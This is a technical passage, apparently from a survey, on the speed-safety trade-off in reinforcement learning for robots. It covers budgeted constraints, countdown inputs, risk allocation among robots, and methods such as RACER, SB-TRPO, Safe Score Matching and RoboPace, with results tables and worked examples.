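Random starting limits matter because an agent that always pursues reward may never practise caution. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, using a maze with two corridors, one risky with high rewards and one safe with low rewards. An agent that explored only for reward gathered nearly all its experience in the risky corridor, and the policy trained on it did badly under tight limits. When the researchers drew the starting limit at random, the agent explored both corridors and its policy did well across the whole range of limits.

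### A driver with an adjustable limit

The budget in this work is the expected safety cost the policy may still incur. At each step, the policy receives this budget, then chooses both an action and the budget for the next step. It can also choose randomly between two actions to stay within the budget on average, as the warehouse robot did with its two routes.

Carrara and colleagues simulated a car held up by slow traffic on a two-lane road, with vehicles coming the other way. The car's reward was proportional to its speed, and there was a limit on the share of the episode it could spend in the oncoming lane. With a limit of 0, the car is supposed to stay in its own lane behind the slower vehicles. With a limit of 1, which is no restriction, it immediately moved into the oncoming lane and passed them as fast as it could.

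A single network earned almost as much reward as ten policies that Carrara and colleagues trained separately with different penalties, and its results varied less between training runs. But with the cost limit set to 0, its average cost was still about 0.1, which means it spent roughly a tenth of its time on the wrong side of the road. Cost is also a crude measure of danger, since a second in the oncoming lane counts the same whether the road is empty or a lorry is approaching.

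The driver does not track time, and its driving style changes with how much risk it is still allowed to take. It therefore behaves the same whether it is early or late, as long as its remaining risk allowance is the same.

### Keeping to an average when luck varies

Subtracting each cost from the allowance works when the result of every action is certain. When results vary, this method can leave an agent with no permitted action, even though its plan was acceptable on average.

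Suppose a robot with an allowance of 5 is about to go through a door. Half the time the room behind it is clear, and crossing it uses none of the allowance. Otherwise the room is cluttered, and crossing it uses at least 8. The lowest expected use is 4, so going through is within the allowance. But if the room is cluttered, subtracting what the robot has used so far leaves it with 5 when it needs at least 8.

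Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, solve this with a different update:

b′ = C(s′) + (b − C(s, a)) / γ

where C(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state, and C(s, a) is the lowest expected cost after taking action a in state s. The policy may take only actions for which C(s, a) is no greater than b. Leaving out the discount, the robot at the door has a surplus of 5 − 4 = 1. Its new allowance is 0 + 1 = 1 in the clear room and 8 + 1 = 9 in the cluttered one, which still averages 5.

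Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this rule keeps the average cost within the limit if the values of C are exact. It does not limit the cost of a single trip, so the unlucky robot may now incur a cost of 9. The rule can also exclude some policies that meet the limit. In a small grid world, it earned slightly less than the best possible policy, and the gap closed as the movements became more predictable.

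BCRL learns only from recorded data. It first estimates C from the recorded costs, ignoring reward. It then pairs each recorded step with randomly drawn allowances and trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible. The table compares BCRL with two other methods that can adapt to different cost limits. CAPS switches between several policies according to how much of the cost limit is left, and CDT uses a transformer, a type of sequence model. Rewards are normalised, and costs are multiples of the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation.

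| Navigation task | BCRL: reward | BCRL: cost | CAPS: reward | CAPS: cost | CDT: reward | CDT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.34 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.21 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 1.25 |
| CarButton1 | −0.06 | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 1.60 |
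| CarButton2 | −0.20 | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 1.58 |

BCRL's average cost was within the limit in all 38 tasks of the full comparison. On the four Goal tasks, it earned more reward than CAPS but left much of its cost limit unused. On CarGoal1, it used 43 per cent of the limit, while CDT exceeded the limit by 21 per cent and earned one and a half times as much reward as BCRL. On the two CarButton tasks, BCRL was safe but made no useful progress. Each figure in the table combines results for three cost limits, so we can't tell from it how much faster the robot became as its limit rose.

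A second test used two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The simulated ship had to reach its destination and was penalised whenever it came within 555 metres of another vessel.

| | Reached destination | Time within 555 m of a vessel | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 100% | 30% | 4.44 m/s |
| BCRL | 88% | 26% | 3.65 m/s |
| CAPS | 73% | 23% | 5.67 m/s |

BCRL spent slightly less time close to other ships than the captains did, but it sailed 18 per cent more slowly. At that speed, a 10-kilometre passage would take about 46 minutes, compared with the captains' 38. The other vessels replayed their recorded routes and could not give way, which may have made close encounters harder to avoid. As in the driving study, the budget limits a safety cost, and the policy has no deadline.

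### Searching against a countdown

In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) studied a task with a time budget but no safety cost. A robot has a fixed number of actions to search a home for as many objects of one type, such as chairs, as it can find. Its network receives camera images and a sentence stating how many steps remain.

The network learned by imitating a planning program that ranks unexplored rooms by what the robot can expect to find there in the time left. To measure the value of the countdown, Meher and colleagues trained a second network on the same demonstrations without it. These are the percentages of reachable objects found in 100 searches per budget:

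| | 150 steps | 400 steps | 800 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 28.3 | 35.5 | 38.8 | 44.8 |
| Trained without the countdown | 28.5 | 51.6 | 59.5 | 63.5 |
| Trained with the countdown | 31.6 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 72.7 |
| Planning program | 45.7 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 98.0 |

The countdown raised scores by 3 to 9 percentage points. Each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the consistent improvement is better evidence that the countdown helps than any single difference. Most of the improvement over the original network came from the demonstrations rather than the countdown.

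The network also responded to the countdown before time ran out. When the researchers changed only the stated budget, from 150 steps to 2,000, the robot's route changed after 2 to 11 actions in all six tests. In a real home with 14 chairs, a four-legged robot found an average of 3.4 chairs with a budget of 50 steps and 9.2 with 2,000. It searched near its starting point with 50 steps and made longer trips to other rooms with larger budgets.

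A short time budget therefore made the robot choose nearby objects over distant rooms with unknown contents, whereas the car in the queue takes risks when it is short of time. The difference comes from the robot's reward, which counts each chair separately, so a robot with little time benefits from collecting the ones it can see.

### Sharing a risk limit among robots

A team can also shift parts of its budget between robots. In *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, the budget is a limit on the team's total risk, which the planner divides among the robots.

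Suppose a planner must keep the combined collision risk of two robots to at most 4 per cent. Each robot has a shortcut with a 4 per cent risk, which would save the first robot 60 steps and the second 10. If the planner allows each robot 2 per cent, neither can take its shortcut, but giving the first robot the full 4 per cent saves 60 steps. The chance that at least one robot collides can't exceed the sum of their separate risks, so the team stays within its limit however the planner divides the allowance.

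Deadlines could change the best way to divide the allowance. If the first robot has plenty of time and the second would otherwise arrive 5 steps late, the second should get the allowance, even though its shortcut saves less time.

### What can go wrong

A network may respond badly to budgets that weren't used in its training. Meher and colleagues trained theirs with budgets of 50, 150, 400, 800, 1,200 and 2,000 steps and tested it only on budgets from that list, so their results don't show what the robot would do with 300 steps or 5,000. For longer budgets, a designer can cap the input so that the network receives 2,000 until fewer steps than that remain. The robot will hurry more than it needs to, but the input will stay within the range used in training. A cap can't help with a budget shorter than any used in training.

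The scale of the input can cause a similar problem. Pardo and colleagues rescaled the remaining time to a range of −1 to 1. If a designer does this separately for each time budget, an input of 0 means 500 steps left in a 1,000-step episode but 100 in a 200-step one. A robot deciding whether a 140-step detour will fit needs the number of steps left.

Errors in the cost estimates can also cause a policy to exceed its limit, as may have happened with the driver whose limit was 0. Brahmanage and Kumar found that stopping the training of their cost estimator early increased violations only slightly. But their results were sensitive to a setting that controls how strongly the estimator favours low costs. In the BallRun task, changing it from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the cost from 0.07 to 3.09 times the limit. In DroneRun, the same change cut the reward from 0.58 to 0.16. The proof that the average cost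 stays within the limit assumes exact estimates, so it does not cover errors caused by a poor choice of setting.

The agent may also use up its whole allowance near the end of an episode. Unused allowance has no value after the episode, so a robot with 10 steps left and 10 units of allowance can gain by driving through a hazard for even a tiny reward. This resembles the dive at the end of an episode in Hopper, except that the agent stays within its total limit. Carrara and colleagues define the best policy as the one that uses the least allowance among those with the highest reward. This rules out risks that bring no reward but still permits large risks for small gains. A small penalty for each unit of allowance used would discourage those too, and a cap on unsafe steps within any 50-step stretch would prevent bursts of unsafe steps.

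Discounting makes it more attractive to incur costs late. When the limit applies to a discounted sum of costs, the simple update becomes b′ = (b − c) / γ, so unused allowance grows at every step. With γ = 0.99, a robot that starts with 5 units and avoids all hazards for 100 steps ends up with 13.7. A limit on the undiscounted sum avoids this growth.

Deadlines can also change during a trip. A policy can respond to a new deadline if it receives the number of steps remaining, but not if it only counts the steps since the start. In the two-aisle example, suppose the robot leaves the first aisle after 70 steps and learns that its deadline has moved from step 145 to step 130. With 60 steps left, it can still arrive through the oily lane. If the deadline moves to step 115, neither lane is fast enough. The robot kept no time in reserve because it planned as though the deadline were fixed. Training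 with deadlines that sometimes change midway would reward it for keeping some.

Even a network with a countdown may respond slowly to such a change. Meher and colleagues examined 84 pairs of situations in which the planning program's first action depended on the budget. Their network chose correctly for both budgets about as often as expected by chance, although its routes for the two budgets diverged later. A delay of a few actions matters little in a long search, but it could be serious for a robot that has just reached a junction.

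### Time and safety together

None of these studies gave a learned policy both a clock and a safety allowance. Brahmanage and Kumar extend their method to several costs, each with its own allowance. A designer could include time by giving every step a cost of 1, but this would not set a deadline, because their update limits average costs and gives a larger allowance to a robot that has had bad luck. A robot delayed by a forklift would get extra time, just as the robot in the cluttered room gets a larger safety allowance.

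A fixed deadline needs the plain countdown, τ′ = τ − 1, whatever happens on the way. Which rule the safety allowance follows depends on whether the limit applies to each trip or to the average. If it applies to the average, the estimate of the lowest future cost also needs the time left as an input, because a robot with 10 steps left has less time to incur costs than one with 100.

An experiment could train four policies on the same task, giving one the clock, one the safety allowance, one both and one neither. Testing them at several deadlines and safety limits, including some outside the training range, would show how much each input contributes and whether a trained network can match the warehouse calculation.

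## Can an agent become faster without becoming less safe?

A clock and a safety allowance help a robot decide when a risk is worth taking. A robot that drives, sees or learns better may not need to take that risk. To judge whether it no longer has to trade safety for speed, we need to know how well it performed before it was improved.

### Along the frontier or beyond it

On the warehouse's speed-safety frontier, the safety cost drops from 8 to 0 once the deadline reaches 140 steps. Here are three ways to change the robot:

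| Change | Steps | Safety cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes the dry detour instead of the shortcut | 100 → 140 | 8 → 0 | It moves along the frontier |
| It learns to drive the detour at full speed | 200 → 140 | 0 → 0 | It reaches the frontier |
| It gets a camera that covers a blind corner on the detour | 149 → 140 | 0 → 0 | The frontier itself moves |

Only the first change gives up speed for safety. When the robot learns to drive the detour at full speed, it saves 60 steps without becoming less safe, because its old policy was slower than necessary. The camera lets the robot safely meet a 145-step deadline, which no amount of training could have achieved alone, because without the camera a careful robot had to slow down at the detour's blind corner.

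We can calculate how much speed a better view allows. If the robot must always be able to stop within the distance D that it can see, the earlier stopping-distance formula gives a top speed of

v = b × (√(r² + 2D/b) − r)

where b is the braking deceleration and r the reaction time. With the earlier values of 1 metre per second squared and 0.2 seconds, a view of 0.7 metres allows 1 metre per second, and a view of 1.4 metres allows 1.49. Halving the reaction time instead allows only 1.09. A robot whose motors can't exceed 1 metre per second gains nothing from either.

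Tomilin and colleagues tested something similar in their *Doom* tasks by recolouring the agent's camera images so that all objects of one kind had the same colour. This made weapons, obstacles and walls easier to tell apart. In the task of collecting weapons without carrying too much, the agent's reward rose by 21 per cent at a similar safety cost.

### A car that raises its own speed limit

When a robot learns in the real world, its early mistakes can damage it. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a tenth-scale model car in the real world to drive fast over rough ground. Their method penalises actions whose results the car can't yet predict, and lets it go faster as its predictions improve.

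Several neural networks each predict the range of returns that an action may bring. The algorithm pools these ranges and scores the action by the CVaR of the pool, taken here as the average of the worst half of outcomes. Suppose one network predicts a return of exactly 10 and another predicts exactly 4. The worst half of the pooled outcomes is 4, so the action scores 4. Computing the CVaR of each prediction separately and averaging the results would give 7, so pooling lowers the score when the networks disagree. The car therefore prefers an action for which both networks predict exactly 7, because that action scores 7.

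The car starts with a low speed limit, which training raises or lowers to improve the same CVaR. Another training term makes the networks' predictions more uncertain for actions beyond the limit, so high speeds are rated as risky until the car has some experience close to them. The limit therefore rises only as fast as the networks' predictions become more certain.

Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with SAC, which predicts only averages, on an outdoor figure-of-eight course:

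| Method | Failures in training | Failures above 2 m/s | Final lap time | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 | 2 | 5.9 s | 2.92 m/s |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 s | 3.32 m/s |

RACER's car was faster and failed half as often, but the two methods had only six failures between them. If both were equally prone to failure, six failures would split unevenly about 69 per cent of the time.

The simulations provide better evidence. Each method was trained five times for 250,000 steps, on flat and on bumpy ground, and a rollover counted as a failure.

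| Method | Flat: rollovers | Flat: final speed | Bumpy: rollovers | Bumpy: final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 273 | 5.93 m/s | 315 | 4.24 m/s |
| SAC with a network that vetoes unsafe actions | 245 | 5.91 m/s | 265 | 3.99 m/s |
| WCSAC, an earlier CVaR method | 253 | 2.33 m/s | 445 | 3.85 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
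| RACER without pooled uncertainty | 122 | 6.1 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

RACER beat every earlier method on both speed and safety. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that rare disasters distort the predictions of the other methods, so a car that crashes less also learns better. The rising speed limit prevented dozens of rollovers and reduced speed by at most 0.11 metres per second, well within the variation between runs.

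A cautious policy based on the worst 10 per cent of outcomes made the car both faster and safer than a risk-neutral policy did, so the risk-neutral policy had not reached the best possible trade-off between speed and safety. When the policy was based on only the worst 5 per cent or less, the car's performance fell sharply.

These failures all happened during training, so the counts don't show how often the finished policy crashes. The agent was rewarded for speed towards the next checkpoint and had no deadline. The method also needs some actions that are safe from the start, such as driving slowly. Driving slowly would not help a robot that people walk into when it stops.

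### A fast policy with a fallback

Four-legged robots can run quickly, but earlier navigation systems kept them below 1 metre per second to avoid collisions. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged robot with two policies. Under the agile policy, the robot runs to the goal as fast as it can while avoiding obstacles. A recovery policy takes over when a separate network predicts that the agile policy will fail.

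The prediction is a reach-avoid value:

V(s) = max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(s′)}}

Here s′ is the next state under the agile policy, ζ is positive when the robot is in a failure state such as a collision, and l is zero or less when the robot is at the goal. V is zero or less only if the agile policy will reach the goal without failing on the way.

In a three-step run that ends at the goal, suppose ζ is −0.6 and l is −0.1 on the last step, so V is −0.1 there. If the robot hits a bin on the second step, ζ and V are both 0.2 on that step. V is also 0.2 on the first step, even though the robot isn't touching anything yet, because the formula carries the collision's value back to earlier steps. Without the bin, V would be −0.1 on all three steps.

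The network learns these values from simulated runs of the agile policy. The robot switches to the recovery policy when V reaches a threshold just below zero. It then searches for a forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate that together bring it closer to the goal while keeping V below the threshold. The recovery policy carries out that movement, and the agile policy resumes once V is low enough.

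In demonstrations, the robot averaged 2.1 metres per second in a hall with fixed and moving obstacles and 1.5 in a dim corridor with people walking. Its highest speed was 3.1 metres per second. These figures come from individual runs, so they show how fast the robot can go but not how often it collides.

Whether a switch like this saves time depends on the alternative. Suppose the warehouse robot takes 140 steps to drive the dry aisle at full speed, and each switch to a recovery policy adds 8. Every switch then makes the trip longer than it would be under the fast policy alone, and a switch triggered by a false alarm brings no benefit. With a 150-step deadline, the robot can switch once and still arrive on time, but a second switch would make it late.

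If the fast policy is too dangerous to use alone, however, the robot may otherwise have to drive slowly everywhere, which takes 200 steps. A robot with a fallback is faster than that if it switches at most seven times. The fallback therefore saves time where danger is rare, but in a crowded aisle the slow policy may be quicker.

The robot also needs enough room for the recovery policy to work. At 2 metres per second, the warehouse robot takes 2.4 metres to stop, so a warning 1 metre from a hazard comes too late for braking, though the robot may still be able to swerve. Lowering the threshold for V makes the robot switch to the recovery policy earlier, which makes the trip safer but longer, so the designer still has to trade speed against safety.

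### Asking for part of the possible improvement

The RACER and *Agile But Safe* studies are two years old. More recent work has tried to improve reward and safety together on Safety-Gymnasium, including under a cost limit of zero, where many methods produce agents that do nothing.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) traces part of this collapse to how CPO lowers safety cost. When a policy is over the cost limit and CPO can't bring it within the limit in one update, CPO cuts safety cost as much as that update allows and ignores reward. For example, if a robot often bumps into the shelves in an aisle leading to its goal, the quickest way to reduce the bumps is to enter the aisle less often. The robot then never learns to drive down the aisle without hitting the shelves, which would have brought both safety and reward.

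Each SB-TRPO update is required to achieve only a fraction β of the largest possible reduction in cost, which leaves room to pursue reward. Suppose the current cost is 20, the lowest cost reachable in one update is 16, and β is 0.75. The update must then lower the cost by at least 3, and the algorithm seeks to maximize reward subject to that requirement.

The algorithm calculates one step that is best for reward and one that is best for safety, then mixes them. For example, if the cost must fall by 3, and the reward step would raise it by 1 while the safety step would lower it by 4, the algorithm uses 20 per cent of the reward step and 80 per cent of the safety step, since 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3. If the reward step would lower the cost by 3 or more, the algorithm uses that step alone.

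For problems with a finite number of states, Wagner and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind lead to the lowest possible cost. If β is below 1, they also lead to the highest reward available at that cost. The proof does not cover the approximate updates used to train a neural network.

The researchers compared the method with ten others, each with a cost limit of 0, over 20 million training steps and five runs. These are the results for the level 2 Goal task with the Point robot:

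| Method | Reward | Cost | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| P3O | 0.1 | 36 | 64% |
| RCPO | 0.0 | 12 | 85% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| PCPO | −1.6 | 18 | 81% |
| CPPO-PID | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

SB-TRPO falls between methods that reach goals dangerously and methods that hardly reach them. PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward but had more than twice the safety cost. Every method with a lower safety cost than SB-TRPO had a reward near or below zero. On the same task with the Car robot, SB-TRPO had a reward of 2.1 and again a safety cost of 18.

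A cost of 18 is far above the target of zero. If 32 per cent of episodes account for all of it, those episodes average about 56 unsafe steps each. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards when the robot is in use.

### Near-zero cost at a speed limit

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) came much closer to zero, but on different tasks. Its method learns a second value, which estimates the worst violation still to come if the robot does its best to avoid one. Where the robot can stay safe, it is trained to favour the safe actions with the most reward. Where a violation is already unavoidable, it is trained only to make the violation as small as possible.

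The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from a random action and refines it in several stages. Most other methods choose actions from a bell curve, which works well when there is one best action. But if a robot can pass an obstacle by steering 30 degrees left or right, a bell curve centred between those angles makes steering straight at the obstacle the most likely action. A diffusion policy can learn both routes.

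The table gives results for two of Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, with the simulated robots Swimmer and HalfCheetah:

| Method | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| RAC | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| ALGD | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| Safe Score Matching | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

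On HalfCheetah, the new method had higher reward and lower cost than RESPO, CAL and ALGD. RAC had a high reward, but two of its five training runs exceeded the speed limit at almost every step.

If a cost of 25 is acceptable, ALGD or perhaps RAC would be a better choice on Swimmer, although RAC's reward varied widely between runs. CAL and ALGD were trained with a cost limit of 25, so their training gave no incentive to reduce cost to zero. Part of the difference in cost therefore comes from the limit the designers chose.

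Unlike those two tasks, the level 1 Goal task with the Car robot involves finding a way past hazards. In the study's one comparison on this task, a diffusion policy had more reward and less cost than a bell-curve policy with the same kind of limit on average cost. Some of the apparent conflict between speed and safety may therefore come from policies that are too simple to represent the best behaviour.

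### Starting with easier levels

An agent can also be too cautious because it encountered the hazards before it had learned the task. Tomilin and colleagues plotted where their agent went while it learned Remedy Rush, a *Doom* task in which it collects health items and avoids poison. The agent first wandered at random, then learned to collect everything quickly, including the poison. It then limited its movements to pick up less poison, and later learned to avoid the poison while moving freely.

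On the hardest level, the agent may never get that far. One agent therefore trained for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn, while another, for comparison, spent all 300 million on the hardest. Both used PPOPID, which adjusts the penalty on safety cost with a feedback controller. The first row comes from the benchmark's main experiments, in which agents trained for longer.

| Training | Remedy Rush: reward | Remedy Rush: cost | Collateral Damage: reward | Collateral Damage: cost |
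|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only, 500 million steps | 13.51 | 5.14 | 14.51 | 4.97 |
| Hardest level only, 300 million steps | 6.65 | 3.89 | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| Three levels in turn, 300 million steps | 18.82 | 4.90 | 15.32 | 5.22 |

In Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at distant targets and must avoid hitting neutral bystanders, also training on easier levels raised the reward by a third and left the cost almost unchanged. In Remedy Rush, it nearly tripled the reward but raised the cost by a quarter. Even after 500 million steps in Remedy Rush, the agent that trained only on the hardest level had a lower reward and a slightly higher cost than the agent that also trained on easier levels. Tomilin and colleagues chose these two tasks because PPOPID did much worse on their harder levels, so training on easier levels may help less in other tasks.

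### Speeding up slow robot policies

Robots that learn by imitating people are often slow because the people demonstrating a task tend to put success before speed. Replaying the same movements faster is risky because the robot may overshoot when it touches something.

*RoboPace* (Shirasaka, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) keeps the path a policy has chosen and changes only its timing. It uses a camera on each wrist and a geometric model of the robot to predict when a hand is about to touch something. Near contact, the hand moves at no more than 2 centimetres per second in most tasks. Elsewhere, the arm moves almost as fast as its motors allow. The warehouse robot does the same when it slows down only at the blind corner.

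A two-armed robot tried five jobs, including putting socks in a container and building a pyramid of cups, ten times each. With RoboPace it succeeded in 32 of 50 trials, compared with 22 when it did everything slowly and 4 when it did everything fast. On four of the five jobs, successful trials with RoboPace took about half as long as the slow ones. When the motors' limits alone determined the speed, without the contact predictions, the robot succeeded once.

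The speed allowed near contact still involved a trade-off. Shirasaka and colleagues tested three values on the second stage of the pyramid, with six ways of blending one movement into the next. Adding up their results gives:

| Speed limit near contact | Successes in 30 trials | Average time of successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm/s | 25 | 23 to 33 s |
| 2 cm/s | 19 | 13 to 22 s |
| 4 cm/s | 7 | 8 to 10 s |

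With no time limit, 1 centimetre per second is the best of the three speeds, but with a limit of 20 seconds, 2 centimetres per second would probably be better.

*SpeedAug* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2025) retrains the policy instead. It speeds up the recorded demonstrations by random amounts so that the policy learns to act at many tempos. Reinforcement learning then selects and refines the tempos that work, using a reward for finishing that is discounted over time to favour speed. Nam and colleagues report that simulated robots became two to three times faster, with success rates above 99 per cent. On a real robot that put blocks in a box, 16 minutes of practice raised the rate from 11.4 to 20.76 successes per minute, an increase of 82 per cent (the paper gives 88).

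Neither study measures safety separately from success. In the RoboPace tests, an operator stopped the robot before any collision and recorded a failure, so a near-collision counts the same as losing grip on a sock. The SpeedAug researchers counted how many times a person had to reset the system per success, either because the robot was stuck or because it was doing something dangerous. This figure did not get worse, but if it stays the same while successes per minute rise by 82 per cent, resets per hour also rise by 82 per cent, and a supervisor might not consider that equally safe. Nam and colleagues also warn that the robot tries out many tempos early in retraining, which may be unsafe.

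### Does the trade-off disappear?

When a new method beats an old one on both speed and safety, the old one may have been badly tuned. Suppose the new policy takes 150 steps with a safety cost of 3, and the old one took 160 steps with a cost of 4. If the old method could have taken 145 steps with a cost of 3 under a different penalty, the new method is not an improvement. A fair comparison gives each method the same training, tries several levels of caution for each, and compares their speeds at equal cost.

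Wagner and colleagues made a partial check of this kind. They repeated the tests with a cost limit of 15 instead of zero, because the zero limit might have put the older methods at a disadvantage. On the easier tasks, those methods became less safe and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but became clearly less safe. The strict limit was therefore probably not the main reason for the older methods' poor results.

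An improved method can still have a trade-off between safety and reward. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 moved SB-TRPO's results along a nearly straight line toward more safety and less reward. The older methods were mostly below this line. SB-TRPO therefore offered better combinations of safety and reward, but the designer still had to choose how much reward to give up for safety.

The same happened with Safe Score Matching. The algorithm checks several possible actions to judge whether a state is safe. When Li and colleagues raised the number of actions from 8 to 32 in a simulated drone task, they no longer observed any violations, but the drone ended its flight farther from the target.

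Tomilin and colleagues also found a trade-off when they trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits looser and tighter than usual. The tighter limit lowered the reward, but in some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in the limit. Where the frontier between speed and safety is nearly flat, a designer can make a robot much safer with very little loss of speed, so it is worth testing more than one limit before accepting a slower robot.

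Some combinations of speed and safety are impossible for any algorithm. The warehouse robot would have to average 1.17 metres per second to get through the 14-metre dry aisle in 120 steps, or 12 seconds, but its top speed is 1 metre per second. A designer can check this before training by dividing the length of the shortest safe route by the robot's top speed. If the result is longer than the deadline, an agent that arrives on time must have gone through the hazard.

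Even with faster motors, the robot would have to see at least 0.91 metres ahead to stop in time at that speed. Better training might help with this, for instance by teaching the robot to judge distances more accurately from the same camera, but it can't shorten the aisle. If faster motors aren't available, the owner has to extend the deadline, clean up the oil or accept that the robot will drive through it.
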